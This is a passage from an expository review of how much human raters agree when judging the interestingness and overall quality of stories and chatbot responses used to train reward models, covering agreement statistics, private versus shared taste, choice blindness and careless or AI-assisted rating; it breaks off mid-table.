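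A rating task can also specify whose interest counts. Tan and colleagues studied real online chats in which teachers taught English to second-language learners. They excluded native speakers as raters because a native speaker might find a lesson dull just for being easy. Raters were told to judge as the teacher or the student would, not by their own preferences. They also scored "expected interestingness", a prediction of how interested they would be after the next message.

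| Wording | Whose interest counts | How an honest answer could be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs: "interesting to you" | The rater's | The rater misreads their own reaction |
| LaMDA: "someone's attention" | An unspecified person's | The rater misjudges other people |
| English lessons: interestingness | The teacher's or student's | The rater misjudges that person |
| English lessons: expected interestingness | The same person's, one message later | The next message is better or worse than expected |

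Naming a person narrows the question only as far as raters can imagine being that person. All but four of the raters whose English level the study reports were upper-intermediate or above, so a lesson for a weaker student might have seemed easy to them. The instructions also conflicted. Tan and colleagues adapted LaMDA's definition by changing "someone's" attention to the rater's own, but they also told raters to set their own preferences aside.

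## How far raters disagree

Much of the evidence on how much raters agree about how interesting a text is comes from short stories. More studies have asked raters which of two responses is better overall. In those studies, raters typically agree 60% to 80% of the time, compared with about 50% if they were guessing.

### Interest, engagement and surprise in stories

*The Next Chapter* (Xie, Cohn and Lau, 2023) compared stories written by people, by GPT-3 (an OpenAI model from 2020) and by several smaller systems. Raters from Amazon Mechanical Turk scored 320 stories from 1 to 5 on five criteria, with three raters per story. Fifteen university volunteers then scored a separate set in the same way. The researchers correlated each rater's scores with the average of the other two, so 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship. The table averages the results over five-sentence everyday stories,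 ten-sentence fiction and news reports.

| Criterion | Mechanical Turk raters | University volunteers |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance to the title | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Logic | 0.70 | 0.48 |
| Coherence | 0.68 | 0.51 |
| Interestingness | 0.57 | 0.40 |
| Fluency | 0.54 | 0.38 |

Both groups agreed least about fluency and interestingness. The disagreement about fluency surprised the researchers, who found that some raters were much stricter about grammar than others. The interestingness question was "How enjoyable do you find the story?", so raters were judging enjoyment, which can differ from interest.

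Raters seldom gave exactly the same score. All three Mechanical Turk raters gave the same score for interestingness on 13% to 22% of stories, depending on the kind of story. The volunteers did so on 4% to 10%, compared with 4% for random scoring. On news reports, the volunteers' scores matched exactly about as often as random scores would, but they had a correlation of 0.35, so the volunteers agreed somewhat on which reports were better.

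Exact matches and correlation can even give opposite results. On the everyday stories, the volunteers gave identical scores more often for fluency (39%) than for any other criterion, but the correlation was only 0.42. Most of them gave nearly every story a 4 or 5, which produces many matches but leaves little variation to correlate.

These correlations probably overstate how well raters would agree about the output of current models. Some of the older systems wrote barely coherent stories, and people with different tastes can agree that a readable story is more enjoyable than a garbled one. They have more trouble agreeing when both stories are competent.

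Chhun, Colombo and colleagues (2022), in *Of Human Criteria and Automatic Metrics*, asked about engagement and surprise instead. Their dataset, HANNA, contains 1,056 stories. Each of its 96 prompts has one story by a person and one by each of ten systems. Three Mechanical Turk raters scored every story from 1 to 5 on six criteria. The published intraclass correlations are for the average of the three raters' scores. The last column gives the equivalent reliability for one rater, calculated with the standard formula single = average / (3 − 2 × average).

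| Criterion | Average of three raters (95% interval) | One rater |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity | 0.56 (0.48–0.63) | 0.30 |
| Relevance to the prompt | 0.48 (0.18–0.65) | 0.24 |
| Engagement | 0.46 (0.34–0.55) | 0.22 |
| Empathy with the characters | 0.34 (0.25–0.41) | 0.15 |
| Coherence | 0.29 (0.10–0.48) | 0.12 |
| Surprise at the ending | 0.28 (0.16–0.37) | 0.11 |

Raters' shared view of which stories are more engaging accounts for only 22% of the variation in individual engagement scores. The rest comes from differences between raters and from chance. For example, three raters scored a human-written story about an exterminator who must fight every animal he ever killed. They gave it 4, 2 and 4 for engagement, and 1, 3 and 4 for complexity, even though complexity was the criterion raters agreed on most across the dataset.

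Raters in HANNA agreed more about engagement than about coherence, but the interval for coherence is wide, so that order could be due to chance. Xie and colleagues found less agreement about interestingness than about coherence. Together, the two studies don't establish that raters agree less about interest than about other qualities of a story. Engagement and coherence scores in HANNA were also more closely correlated than any other pair of criteria, with a rank correlation of 0.62, so some of the agreement about engagement may be agreement about which stories made sense.

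Three people supplied more than 78% of HANNA's ratings, so the coefficients largely describe how well those three agreed. No rater saw the same story twice, so it is impossible to measure how consistent each rater was over repeated ratings. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) also lists the lack of literary experts as a limitation of the dataset.

Raters can disagree about a story's structure too. In *Retell, Reward, Repeat*, Liu, Muston and colleagues (2026) asked three raters to judge 200 short stories after a change to the plot. The intraclass correlation of their averaged ratings was 0.67 on whether the events connected rationally, but 0.36 on whether the story was logical. In one story, a man goes to buy a bicycle, forgets his money, and then looks for something else he can afford. One rater called this impossible, while another assumed he had left the bicycle money at home but still had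 some cash on him.

Agreement looks higher in a study that used comparisons. In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) asked three professionals with experience of creative writing to compare stories from a small language model before and after further training. Each judged 500 pairs on seven questions. When asked which story was better overall, all three agreed on 70.8% of pairs, and agreement between any two ranged from 76.8% to 84.8%. Fleiss' kappa, an agreement coefficient for more than two raters, was 0.548.

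The kappa is much lower than the raw agreement because the raters chose the trained model's story 70.5% of the time. Two people who picked it that often at random would agree on 58% of pairs (0.705² + 0.295²).

Another of the seven questions asked which story was "more interesting and original", but Motwani and colleagues report no kappa for it. The question combines two criteria, so a rater who finds one story gripping but derivative has to decide which criterion matters more. The trained model won 66.1% of comparisons on this question, 66.1% on plot and 66.5% on creativity. Its stories may have improved about equally in each respect, or raters may have based several answers on one overall impression.

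### General preference

None of the studies in this part measured interest. In the early OpenAI experiments, Ziegler and colleagues sent 5% of their questions to five different hired raters. Two hired raters picked the same text out of four 38% of the time when judging positive sentiment and 46% of the time when judging summaries, while the researchers agreed with each other about 60% of the time.

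The paper's figures for agreement between researchers and hired raters conflict. The main text gives 38% for sentiment and 46% for summaries, but an appendix table assigns those numbers to pairs of hired raters and gives 44% and 38% for a researcher paired with a hired rater. The chance-corrected value of 0.17 for sentiment therefore probably describes the hired raters' agreement with each other. The researchers checked agreement on only these two tasks, so the paper has no figure for vivid description, the criterion closest to interest.

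Agreement was higher in OpenAI's later InstructGPT project, whose raters ranked four to nine responses to each request. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the raters who produced the training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. A second group, hired without a screening test, agreed 77.3% of the time.

For Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports an average agreement of 63% between the company's researchers and its hired raters on about 320 comparisons, and calls it poor. This figure doesn't show how often the hired raters agreed with each other. Anthropic had let them use their own intuitions about what "helpful" and "harmful" mean. It had also removed every comparison in which the rater chose the weakest available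 strength of preference, so comparisons that raters marked as near-ties can't explain the disagreement.

Raters seem to agree more when asked narrower questions. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), they agreed 61.65% of the time when they gave one overall verdict, 69.00% when they judged only helpfulness, and 66.53% when they judged only safety. We would expect this if some raters gave safety more weight than others in the overall verdict. Rating wit and surprise separately might also increase agreement, but this study didn't test that.

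Agreement also depends on what users ask for. For *HREF* (2024), a benchmark of how well models follow instructions, four native English speakers with university degrees judged each pair of responses. On average, a rater agreed with the others 67.0% of the time, but agreement ranged from 59.5% to 74.3% across 11 categories of request.

### Why a recent dataset reports 0.89

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports a far higher agreement coefficient for an NVIDIA dataset of 40,476 comparisons. Three to five raters scored each comparison on a six-point scale from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no zero. The coefficient, a quadratic-weighted Cohen's kappa, was 0.890 overall, 0.896 for general requests, 0.894 for science and mathematics, 0.897 for code and 0.857 for languages other than English.

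Quadratic weighting counts each disagreement by the square of its size. If one rater answers −1 and another answers 1, they have picked different winners, but their answers are only 2 points apart, so the disagreement counts as 4, compared with 36 for the widest possible gap. The coefficient therefore treats opposite choices as a fairly small disagreement when both raters see only a slight difference between the two options.

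More importantly, Wang and colleagues calculated it after removing much of the disagreement. For each comparison, they kept the three ratings that were closest together. They discarded the comparison if those three differed by more than 2 points or if any rater had called both responses invalid.

We can estimate how much this filter guarantees. Quadratic-weighted kappa is 1 minus the average squared gap between raters divided by the average squared gap expected by chance. When three ratings span at most 2 points, the average squared gap between pairs can't exceed (4 + 4 + 0) / 3, or 2.67. The final preference scores have a standard deviation of 1.95, so chance would produce an average squared gap of at least 2 × 1.95², or 7.6. Even if every remaining comparison had the largest disagreement allowed, kappa would be at least

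1 − 2.67 / 7.6 = 0.65

The actual figure is well above this minimum, so the remaining ratings agree closely, but it doesn't measure how often raters agreed before the filtering. Wang and colleagues attribute the close agreement to careful recruitment and quality control as well as the filtering.

They explain that large disagreement may mean a task is "overly subjective", and it is reasonable to exclude such a task if the aim is a clean signal. However, they also use a request for an engaging story as an example of why developers need human preferences. A filter like this would tend to remove comparisons in which half the raters loved a story and half hated it.

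The agreement figures of 0.890 for HelpSteer3, 0.548 for the story comparisons and 0.46 for engagement in HANNA were calculated differently, so they don't show that raters agree almost twice as well about general quality as about engagement. The HelpSteer3 figure was calculated with credit for near misses, on filtered data. The story figure includes no such credit, and the HANNA figure describes the average of three raters instead of one. The items also differed, and raters agree more when one response is obviously worse. Agreement on two criteria is easiest to compare when the same raters judge both, on the same items and scale.

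### Twenty-five raters for each response

With only three raters per item, it is hard to tell whether people disagree about a response. Three people choosing between two responses by coin flip will all agree a quarter of the time. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) therefore collected 25 judgements per item for part of Infinity-Chat, a dataset of about 26,000 open-ended requests from real chatbot users. More than half of the requests called for creative writing.

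The raters worked on 50 of these requests. For each request, 25 people rated the quality of each of 15 responses from 1 to 5, giving 18,750 ratings in total. For each request, 25 people also compared each of 10 pairs of responses, giving 12,500 comparisons. They could express a strong or weak preference, or call the two responses similar. The raters judged overall quality, not interest, but interest plausibly matters for requests of this kind.

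Jiang and colleagues measured the spread of answers with Shannon entropy:

H = −Σ s log₂ s

where s is the share of raters who gave each answer. If all 25 give a response the same rating, the entropy is 0. If 20 give it one rating and 5 give it another, it is 0.72. If each of the five ratings gets 5 votes, it reaches its maximum of 2.32. For comparisons, the entropies clustered towards the high end, and on some pairs the raters divided almost evenly among all the available answers. The ratings showed a similar pattern.

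However, entropy ignores the order of the scale. An even split between 4 and 5 has the same entropy as an even split between 1 and 5, although only the second is a serious dispute about quality. High entropy can therefore come partly from raters using neighbouring numbers differently.

The study then tested whether automatic scores followed the average human rating. It used six highly ranked reward models, four language models acting as judges, and the probabilities that 56 language models assigned to the responses. All three kinds of score correlated less with human averages on contested items than on the full set. For ratings, the contested items were the 2% to 16% of responses with the highest entropy. The correlations were also weaker among responses of similar quality.

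Jiang and colleagues conclude that models are poorly calibrated where people's preferences diverge, but some of the drop in correlation between model scores and average human ratings would occur even if a reward model were equally accurate everywhere. Suppose the human averages have a standard deviation of 1 point and the reward model's errors, independent of those averages, also have a standard deviation of 1. The correlation is then 1 / √(1² + 1²), or 0.71. Among responses of similar quality, the human averages might have a standard deviation of only 0.5. If the errors stay the same size, the correlation falls to 0.5 / √(0.5² + 1²), or 0.45.

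The same problem affects the contested responses, because ratings spread evenly from 1 to 5 average 3, so the averages bunch together. The researchers found the same drop when they selected items in other ways, but any set of responses of similar quality has a narrow range of average ratings. The result shows that a reward model's ranking is a weaker guide to average opinion on such items, but not that contested responses cause the model to make larger errors.

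Most of *Artificial Hivemind* concerns a separate claim, that different language models give strikingly similar answers. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (September 2026), Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues disputed the evidence for that claim, including the baseline used to judge similarity. Their critique doesn't address the human ratings.

### How disagreement limits accuracy

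If raters disagree, no model can predict every label correctly. Suppose a share p of raters prefers response A to response B. Two raters picked at random agree if both choose A or both choose B, which has probability

p² + (1 − p)²

Without information about the rater, a model predicts a rater's choice most accurately by always picking the more popular response. If a fraction p of raters prefer response A, this prediction is right with probability max(p, 1 − p). For example, if 80% of raters prefer A, two randomly chosen raters agree 68% of the time, and the best possible model is right 80% of the time.

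A dataset contains many pairs with different values of p, and average agreement doesn't reveal how they vary. Agreement of 63% could arise in two very different ways:

- Raters might be unanimous on 26% of pairs and evenly split on the other 74%. They would agree on 0.26 + 0.74 / 2 = 63% of pairs. The best model would be right on all the unanimous pairs and half of the others, which is also 63%.
- Every pair might be equally contested. Solving p² + (1 − p)² = 0.63 gives p = 0.755, so the best model would be right 75.5% of the time.

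All other mixtures fall between these two. If d is the distance between p and one half, agreement on a pair is ½ + 2d² and the best accuracy is ½ + d. Since d is never more than ½, 2d² is never more than d, so the best accuracy can't be lower than the agreement. For a given level of agreement, the average of d, and so the best accuracy, is greatest when every pair has the same d.

| Judgement | Agreement | Best accuracy if pairs are unanimous or evenly split | Best accuracy if all pairs are equally contested |
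|---|---|---|---|
| One overall verdict, *Safe RLHF* | 61.7% | 61.7% | 74.1% |
| Anthropic's researchers and hired raters | 63% | 63% | 75.5% |
| Helpfulness alone, *Safe RLHF* | 69.0% | 69.0% | 80.8% |
| InstructGPT's training raters | 72.6% | 72.6% | 83.6% |
| Best story overall, Motwani and colleagues | about 80.5% | 80.5% | 89.1% |

The calculation assumes that both raters come from the same pool. Anthropic's 63% is the rate at which researchers agreed with hired raters, so it limits a reward model's accuracy only if the two groups have the same preferences. If the hired raters agreed closely with each other but had different standards from the researchers, a reward model could predict the hired raters' labels more accurately than the table suggests.

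InstructGPT's reward models correctly predicted 72.4% of the choices made by raters whose labels they were trained on, and 69.6% of other raters' choices. The first figure is almost the same as the rate at which the raters agreed with one another. The models could have been as accurate as possible, or about 11 percentage points below that limit. To find out, a developer would have to collect several labels for each pair and check whether the disagreement is concentrated in a few pairs or spread across all of them.

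Disagreement among raters limits how accurately a model can predict a single rater's answer. When scored against the majority verdict of a very large panel instead, a model that always picks the more popular response will be right on every pair that isn't tied. Two reward models with reported accuracies of 70% and 90% may therefore be equally good if the first was scored against individual labels and the second against majority labels.

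The photograph comparisons by Abdullahu and Grabner allow a rough estimate of how far raters disagree when they judge interest alone. The result fits a 70–30 split of opinion on every pair. It fits equally well if raters were unanimous on 30% of pairs and evenly split on the rest. In both cases, at least four of five raters would agree on about 56% of pairs. For the second case, the calculation is 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.375, where 0.375 is the rate for coin flips. The best possible model would predict one rater's choice 70% of the time in the first case and 65% in the second.

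## Why raters disagree with each other and with themselves

Raters can disagree because their tastes differ, because they read the question differently, because they didn't read the responses, or because one of them had no preference and clicked at random. Developers need to tell these causes apart because a model can learn a rater's taste if they record who gave each label, but it can't learn anything from a random click. Doing so takes extra data, especially a second answer from the same rater about the same item.

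### Taste and noise

Statisticians break a rating into a sum:

rating = average + item + rater + (item × rater) + noise

Suppose raters score stories for interest from 1 to 10, and the average over all raters and stories is 5. Anne reads a story about cheating at chess. Most people find it a little more interesting than other stories, which adds 1 (item). Anne scores everything generously, which adds 0.5 (rater). She also plays chess, and this story appeals to her more than to most people, which adds 2 (item × rater). She is tired that afternoon, which takes off 0.5 (noise). Her rating is 8. The multiplication sign only marks a term specific to one pairing of rater and item.

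The item term is shared taste, the part of a judgement that raters generally agree on. The item × rater term is private taste, which is stable for each rater but differs between raters. Noise is whatever would change if the same rater judged the same item again.

The rater term is harder to interpret. Someone who scores every story two points below everyone else might be using the scale strictly or might find stories dull. For this reason, *Idiosyncratic and shared contributions shape impressions from voices and faces* leaves the term out of its measure of individual taste. *Once More* (Hönekopp, 2006), a study of facial attractiveness, calculates the results with and without it. The term cancels when a rater compares two responses, because the same person judges both.

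A single rating isn't enough to distinguish private taste from noise. Anne's 8 is 1.5 points above what we would predict from the story's popularity and her generosity as a rater. She might have given it because she loves chess or because she hit the wrong key. If she gives the story another 8 a month later, taste becomes the more likely explanation.

The same reasoning applies to a whole group of raters. Variance measures how much each term differs from one rating to the next. Suppose that, leaving out the rater term, shared taste contributes 0.30 of the variance, private taste 0.40 and noise 0.30. Two raters have only shared taste in common, so their ratings correlate at 0.30. One rater's first and second ratings of the same items also share her private taste, so they correlate at 0.30 + 0.40 = 0.70.

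Averaging five raters leaves the shared part as it was and divides the other two by five. The reliability of the average, which is the correlation to expect with the average of five different raters, is

0.30 / (0.30 + 0.40/5 + 0.30/5) = 0.30 / 0.44 = 0.68

A second group of raters might have no private taste at all and a great deal of noise:

| | Group with private taste | Group without |
|---|---|---|
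| Shared taste | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Private taste | 0.40 | 0 |
| Noise | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Correlation between two raters | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Reliability of the average of five | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Correlation of one rater with herself | 0.70 | 0.30 |

A developer who collected one rating per rater and item would see no difference between these groups. But in the group without private taste, averaging removes only errors, so the average of a huge panel would match what every rater steadily prefers. In the other group, averaging also removes private taste, so even a huge panel's average would correlate with one rater's stable preferences at only √(0.30 / 0.70), or about 0.65.

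Only 22% of the variation in HANNA's engagement scores was common to all raters. Without repeated ratings from the same raters, it is impossible to tell how much of the rest came from personal taste.

### How much taste is private

Psychologists have made the necessary repeated measurements mainly for beauty. Hönekopp took up the question because researchers kept citing the high reliability of average ratings as evidence that people largely agree about which faces are attractive. But a large enough panel makes almost any average reliable. If 80 judges correlate with each other at 0.10, their average rating has a reliability of 0.90. In *Intense Beauty Requires Intense Pleasure*, the average beauty ratings of the images had a reliability of 0.976, while the ratings of two individuals correlated at about 0.40.

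Low agreement between raters can reflect inconsistent ratings rather than private taste. Hönekopp imagines a study in which two judges' ratings correlate at 0.40, and each judge's ratings also correlate at 0.40 with her own earlier ones. Shared taste would then explain all the stable differences in the ratings. In his three experiments, where judges rated the same faces more than once, private taste was about as strong as shared taste.

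The balance between private and shared taste depends heavily on what people are judging. In *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation*, Leder, Goller and colleagues (2016) had 95 women rate 100 faces for attractiveness and 100 abstract artworks for liking. Private taste made up 40% of taste in faces and 75% of taste in the artworks. *Appreciation of singing and speaking voices is highly idiosyncratic* also reports strong private taste in voices.

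How much raters disagree also depends on what they are judging. In *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces*, people's ratings of faces on gender correlated at 0.87 with their own repeat ratings and at 0.79 with other people's. For dominance, the correlations were 0.62 and 0.37. If we divide the gap between the two correlations by the self-correlation, private taste accounts for roughly 9% of the stable variation for gender and 40% for dominance. *Determinants of Shared and Idiosyncratic Contributions to Judgments of Faces* finds more generally that shared taste matters more when people judge something they can see directly, such as masculinity, while private taste matters more for less visible qualities, such as trustworthiness.

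None of these studies asked people to rate interest. Interest is not directly visible in a text and depends on what the reader already knows, so agreement about it is probably closer to agreement about abstract art than about the gender of a face. The shared part of the ratings will still vary with the responses in the dataset. *Determinants of Shared and Idiosyncratic Contributions* found that a more diverse set of faces raised the shared part, and a set of stories ranging from incoherent to gripping should raise it too.

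### Answers without a settled preference

The noise in the formula can come from a rater who has no opinion, has conflicting views, or misread the task. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many preference labels don't record a preference. They distinguish four kinds of answer, with examples from PRISM, a dataset in which people scored chatbots' responses on a 100-point scale.

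| Kind of answer | Example | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|
| No real preference | One rater scored the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 | Discard it or give it less weight |
| A preference built on the spot | One rater scored the same neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 and 54 | Improve the question and interpret with caution |
| Faulty measurement | One rater gave 47 and 1 to a reply that merely repeated the user's message | Fix the question or screen the raters |
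| A genuine preference | Answers stay much the same across occasions and wordings | Train on it and keep differences between raters |

In the second example, the rater may have seen the answer as balanced one time and evasive the other. Both views are reasonable, and the rater had not settled on either before being asked. The third kind covers both careless raters and bad questions, which need quite different remedies.

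The paper proposes several tests. A developer can repeat an item later to see whether the rater has a stable answer, or reword it without changing the meaning to see whether the answer depends on surface details. Reordering the responses, such as by swapping sides in a comparison, shows whether the rater favours a position. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) describes an old psychology experiment in which people chose between four identical pairs of stockings and picked the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. They gave reasons, but none of them mentioned position.

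A rater can pass all of these tests and still label the wrong quality if she consistently misreads the criterion, for example by taking "interesting" to mean "useful".

#### What the tests found

In PRISM, Ghafouri and colleagues found 683 pairs of very similar items scored by the same person. The scores differed by at least 15 points in 136 of them (20%). Only 65 of those 136 pairs had identical responses, though, and a rater may reasonably score different responses differently. The researchers then kept the 44 cases where the prompt, response and model were all the same. They attributed 57% of these to the rater having no real preference, 32% to a preference formed on the spot, 9% to faulty measurement, and the one remaining case (2%) to a genuine but unsettled view.

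These percentages cover only the 44 cases in which an answer changed when the question was repeated, so they don't show how common each kind is among labels in general. Since repetition gave the same result in every case, the researchers told the kinds apart by reading the content and judging whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about it. As expected with this method, all 18 cases involving greetings and other small talk were classed as "no real preference". The classification is sensible, but it rests more on the researchers' judgement of the content than on the raters' behaviour.

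To study the effect of rewording, researchers used PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated how harmful prompts were from 0 to 100. The researchers thought three pairs of prompts made the same request in different words.

| Subject of the two prompts | Average ratings | Raters whose scores differed by over 30 points |
|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 and 6.2 | 5.0% |
| Finding weaknesses in an app | 48.2 and 49.3 | 22.2% |
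| Overriding a nuclear reactor's controls | 79.6 and 64.7 | 24.2% |

Ghafouri and colleagues interpret the large differences as reactions to wording. That fits the reactor prompts, where the average moved by 15 points, unless raters saw a real difference between rapidly increasing "reactivity" and maximising power output. The app prompts are harder to explain this way, because more than a fifth of raters changed their score a lot, but in both directions, so the changes cancelled out. The same would happen if these raters were simply inconsistent and would have changed their scores on an exact repeat. Isolating the effect of wording requires both reworded and exact repeats, and PluriHarms has no exact ones.

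#### The 18.6% figure

In the paper, removing inconsistent raters changed the majority label, harmful or not harmful, for 18.6% of PluriHarms prompts. To measure inconsistency, the researchers grouped the prompts by theme, such as privacy or self-harm, and calculated how widely each rater's scores varied within a theme. They divided this by the variation in random groups of the same rater's scores. This measure did not use repeated or reworded prompts. The researchers then compared panels of five drawn from the lower and upper halves of the raters, ranked by this ratio.

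A rater who gives a mild privacy question 10 and a serious one 90 looks inconsistent on this measure, although she may just be telling them apart. The measure also varied more between themes (variance 0.036) than between raters (0.008). According to an appendix, labels flipped for 17 prompts when the panels came from the more consistent half of raters, and for 11 when they came from the less consistent half. The more consistent half also gave harm ratings about 13 points higher, so filtering for consistency made the panel stricter as well as supposedly more reliable.

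The result shows that a small panel's majority label can depend on who is on the panel. It is much weaker evidence that a fifth of the labels came from people without real preferences.

#### Does this apply to interest?

PRISM recorded general preference and PluriHarms recorded harm, so neither dataset measures interest. The first kind of answer probably applies most directly to ratings of interest, since hardly anyone finds one polite greeting more interesting than another. Raters also seem likely to form these preferences on the spot, because a response can be witty but shallow, and a rater may notice the wit one day and the shallowness the next.

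Interest may be easier to judge than harm in one respect. A rater can tell from her own experience whether a story held her attention, but to judge a reactor prompt she has to imagine what a stranger would do with the answer. Ratings of interest have no obvious counterpart to the link between inconsistency and leniency, so there is little reason to expect the 18.6% or the 13 points to recur.

An unstable answer can still be informative. A rater who would choose response A on 75% of occasions will contradict herself on 2 × 0.75 × 0.25 = 37.5% of repeats, but over many labels, such raters would still choose A more often. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that training on a weak preference can be defensible.

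Repeating items causes a problem specific to ratings of interest, because a story is no longer new on the second reading. Suppose Anne rates two stories twice, one with a twist ending and the other a quiet character study. The twist can't surprise her again, so she rates that story three points lower the second time, while her rating of the character study stays the same. The test would count the drop as noise, although her taste hasn't changed. A developer with repeat ratings from many people could estimate the usual drop for each story and correct for it. Raters may also remember their first answer and repeat it to seem reliable, which would make the test overstate their consistency.

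To limit this, Ghafouri and colleagues advise leaving at least 20 other items before a repeat. They suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each rater's items and collecting 15 to 20 repeats per person. That many repeats can reveal only severe problems. A rater who clicked at random on comparisons would match her earlier choices on at least 14 of 20 repeats about 6% of the time. A careful rater with many weak preferences might match no more than 14.

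### Forgetting a choice

Wu tested how well raters know their own preferences. Fifty people recruited on Prolific, an online research platform, each compared 20 pairs of chatbot responses from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. They picked the better response in each pair, not the more interesting one. After some of the choices, a new page showed them one response, labeled as the one they had selected, and asked them to explain why. On four trials per person, 200 in all, Wu secretly showed them the response they had rejected.

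Participants pointed out the swap on only 18 trials and raised no objection on the other 91%. Psychologists call this choice blindness. In one case, a participant chose an explanation of why people call Lucifer the morning star. The page then showed the other answer, which says Lucifer is a planet, and the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

Most of the explanations were not like that one. Language models sorted them by which response they described, and Wu checked the classifications.

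| What the explanation described | Trials | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The swapped response, with no objection | 42 | 21.0% |
| The response originally chosen, with no objection | 69 | 34.5% |
| Neither in particular ("Good response. I like it") | 71 | 35.5% |
| The participant noticed and said so | 18 | 9.0% |

On a third of the trials, people gave reasons that fitted their real choice while looking at the response they had not chosen. Nine participants did not object during the task but described the swap in a questionnaire afterwards. Some of the 91% may therefore have noticed something odd and kept quiet, as paid workers might.

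The experiment shows that people often fail to recognise, or at least to report, that a response isn't the one they picked moments earlier. The page made recognition harder by showing one response without its A or B label. The original choice need not have been arbitrary, since a rater could choose the same summary every time she saw the pair and still not recognise it on its own, because the two summaries have nearly the same content. The 91% is also not an error rate for labels, because in ordinary labelling the developer records the click and nobody swaps it afterwards. A separate experiment in the paper reversed labels on purpose to test how a reward model would behave if many of them were wrong.

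Testing the choices themselves would require showing the pairs again, which Wu leaves to future research. The closest evidence in the paper is that participants matched the existing label for a pair 56.1% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Their preferences may have been weak, or firm but different from those of the original raters.

The finding weakens a popular quality check, asking raters for their reasons, because a fluent explanation may just describe whatever text is on the screen. A worker in the photograph study explained a choice with "Love Ferraris!" That may well have been the reason, but the comment alone isn't proof.

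### What raters disagree about

Even careful, consistent raters can want different things from a response. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, looked for these differences in two datasets of general preference. In MultiPref, four people compared each pair of responses. In HelpSteer2, three to five people scored each response for helpfulness, and the researchers treated the difference between two scores as a preference. Raters favoured different responses in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, even after the researchers set aside pairs on which nobody had more than a slight preference.

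Quadratic-weighted kappa, a measure of agreement between raters, was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2. It was 0.890 for HelpSteer3, whose developers had removed the widest disagreements. Zhang and colleagues kept such disagreements in the other two datasets, including HelpSteer2 ratings that the public version leaves out.

They then read samples of the disputed pairs and noted what seemed to divide the raters. Raters could disagree about one pair for several reasons, so the percentages overlap.

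| Apparent cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Layout, such as lists and headings | 20% | 32% |
| A request with more than one valid reading | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

The remaining categories concern refusals. Errors contributed to at most a quarter of disputes, and the researchers conclude that most disagreement comes from raters' individual preferences rather than their mistakes.

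Raters can disagree because the user's request is unclear. For example, one user wrote "Pretend you are a postgresql server", referring to a type of database software. One response described itself as a robust and scalable server, and the other displayed a database prompt and waited for a command. Raters who disagreed here may have liked the same qualities in a response but guessed differently at what the user wanted. This ambiguity is in the request and adds to any ambiguity in a word like "interesting", so rewriting the rating question won't remove it.

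Aesthetic taste is the category closest to interest. It covers creative requests, such as a recipe for refried beans in the style of Lewis Carroll's nonsense poem "Jabberwocky". Readers may disagree about which of two competent attempts is better, even when neither contains an error. The technical level of a response matters too, since an explanation of Schrödinger's cat that suits a newcomer may bore a physicist.

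The percentages are rough. The researchers developed their categories on 100 disputed pairs from each dataset and checked them on 50 more, where three of them labelled the causes independently and agreed with a kappa of just under 0.6. A larger problem is that they inferred the causes from the responses, without asking the raters or having them judge the pairs again. In one of their examples, one response has 356 words and the other 53. Length would look like an obvious cause of disagreement there even if one of the raters had clicked at random. The study makes a good case that raters had real reasons to disagree, but only repeated ratings could show how much of the disagreement was stable.

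### Careless and AI-assisted rating

Rating instructions can leave a good deal to the rater's judgement. *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026), a report for the news site 404 Media, describes how hundreds of contractors rate ChatGPT's responses for OpenAI. They read a real user's prompt, summarise what the user seems to want, and then rate and critique several responses. One of their guides, for example, asks for a style that is "clear, natural and appropriately warm".

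Eight days later, *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) reported that companies supplying this labour had dismissed several contractors for using AI to do the work. One contractor's impression was that people do this, and lose their jobs for it, all the time. Another admitted to it, shared what appeared to be a termination letter, and described the work as joyless. Mercor, one of the suppliers, told Cox that it bans language models and removes anyone it catches using them.

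Reviewers look for repetitive words, typical AI punctuation and suspiciously fast work. They are instructed not to use AI-detection software because it is unreliable. The first two signs appear only in written comments, so a rater who copied a chatbot's choices but wrote the comments herself would be harder to catch.

Labels that raters copy from a chatbot can also look more reliable than honest ones. A chatbot usually gives similar answers when it sees the same pair twice, and two raters who consult the same chatbot will tend to agree. Consistency within and between raters could therefore rise even as the data contains less human judgement. For a criterion like interest, the labels would then reflect the chatbot's output instead of the human taste the developer paid for.

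Random clicking, by contrast, lowers agreement. If careful raters agree on 75% of comparisons and one rater in ten clicks at random, overall agreement falls to 0.81 × 0.75 + 0.19 × 0.50, or about 70%. A fourth contractor, who had trained models for various companies, told Cox that they either "pay zero attention to the results and choose randomly" or deliberately pick the worst response. Sabotage is harder to spot than random clicking, because someone who always picks the worse response is consistent and looks like a person with unusual taste.

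Developers often look for careless raters by checking who disagrees with the majority, which also penalises raters with unusual taste. Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues (2024), in *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift*, describe this as a central difficulty for anyone who wants to keep real disagreement in the data. The alternatives they list include completion times and control items, which are questions so clear that no reasonable person could disagree about the answer. For ratings of interest, a control item might ask raters to compare a lively anecdote with a single sentence repeated ten times.

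Each type of rater should leave a different pattern in comparisons:

| Rater | Same pair again | Same pair with sides swapped | Control pair |
|---|---|---|---|
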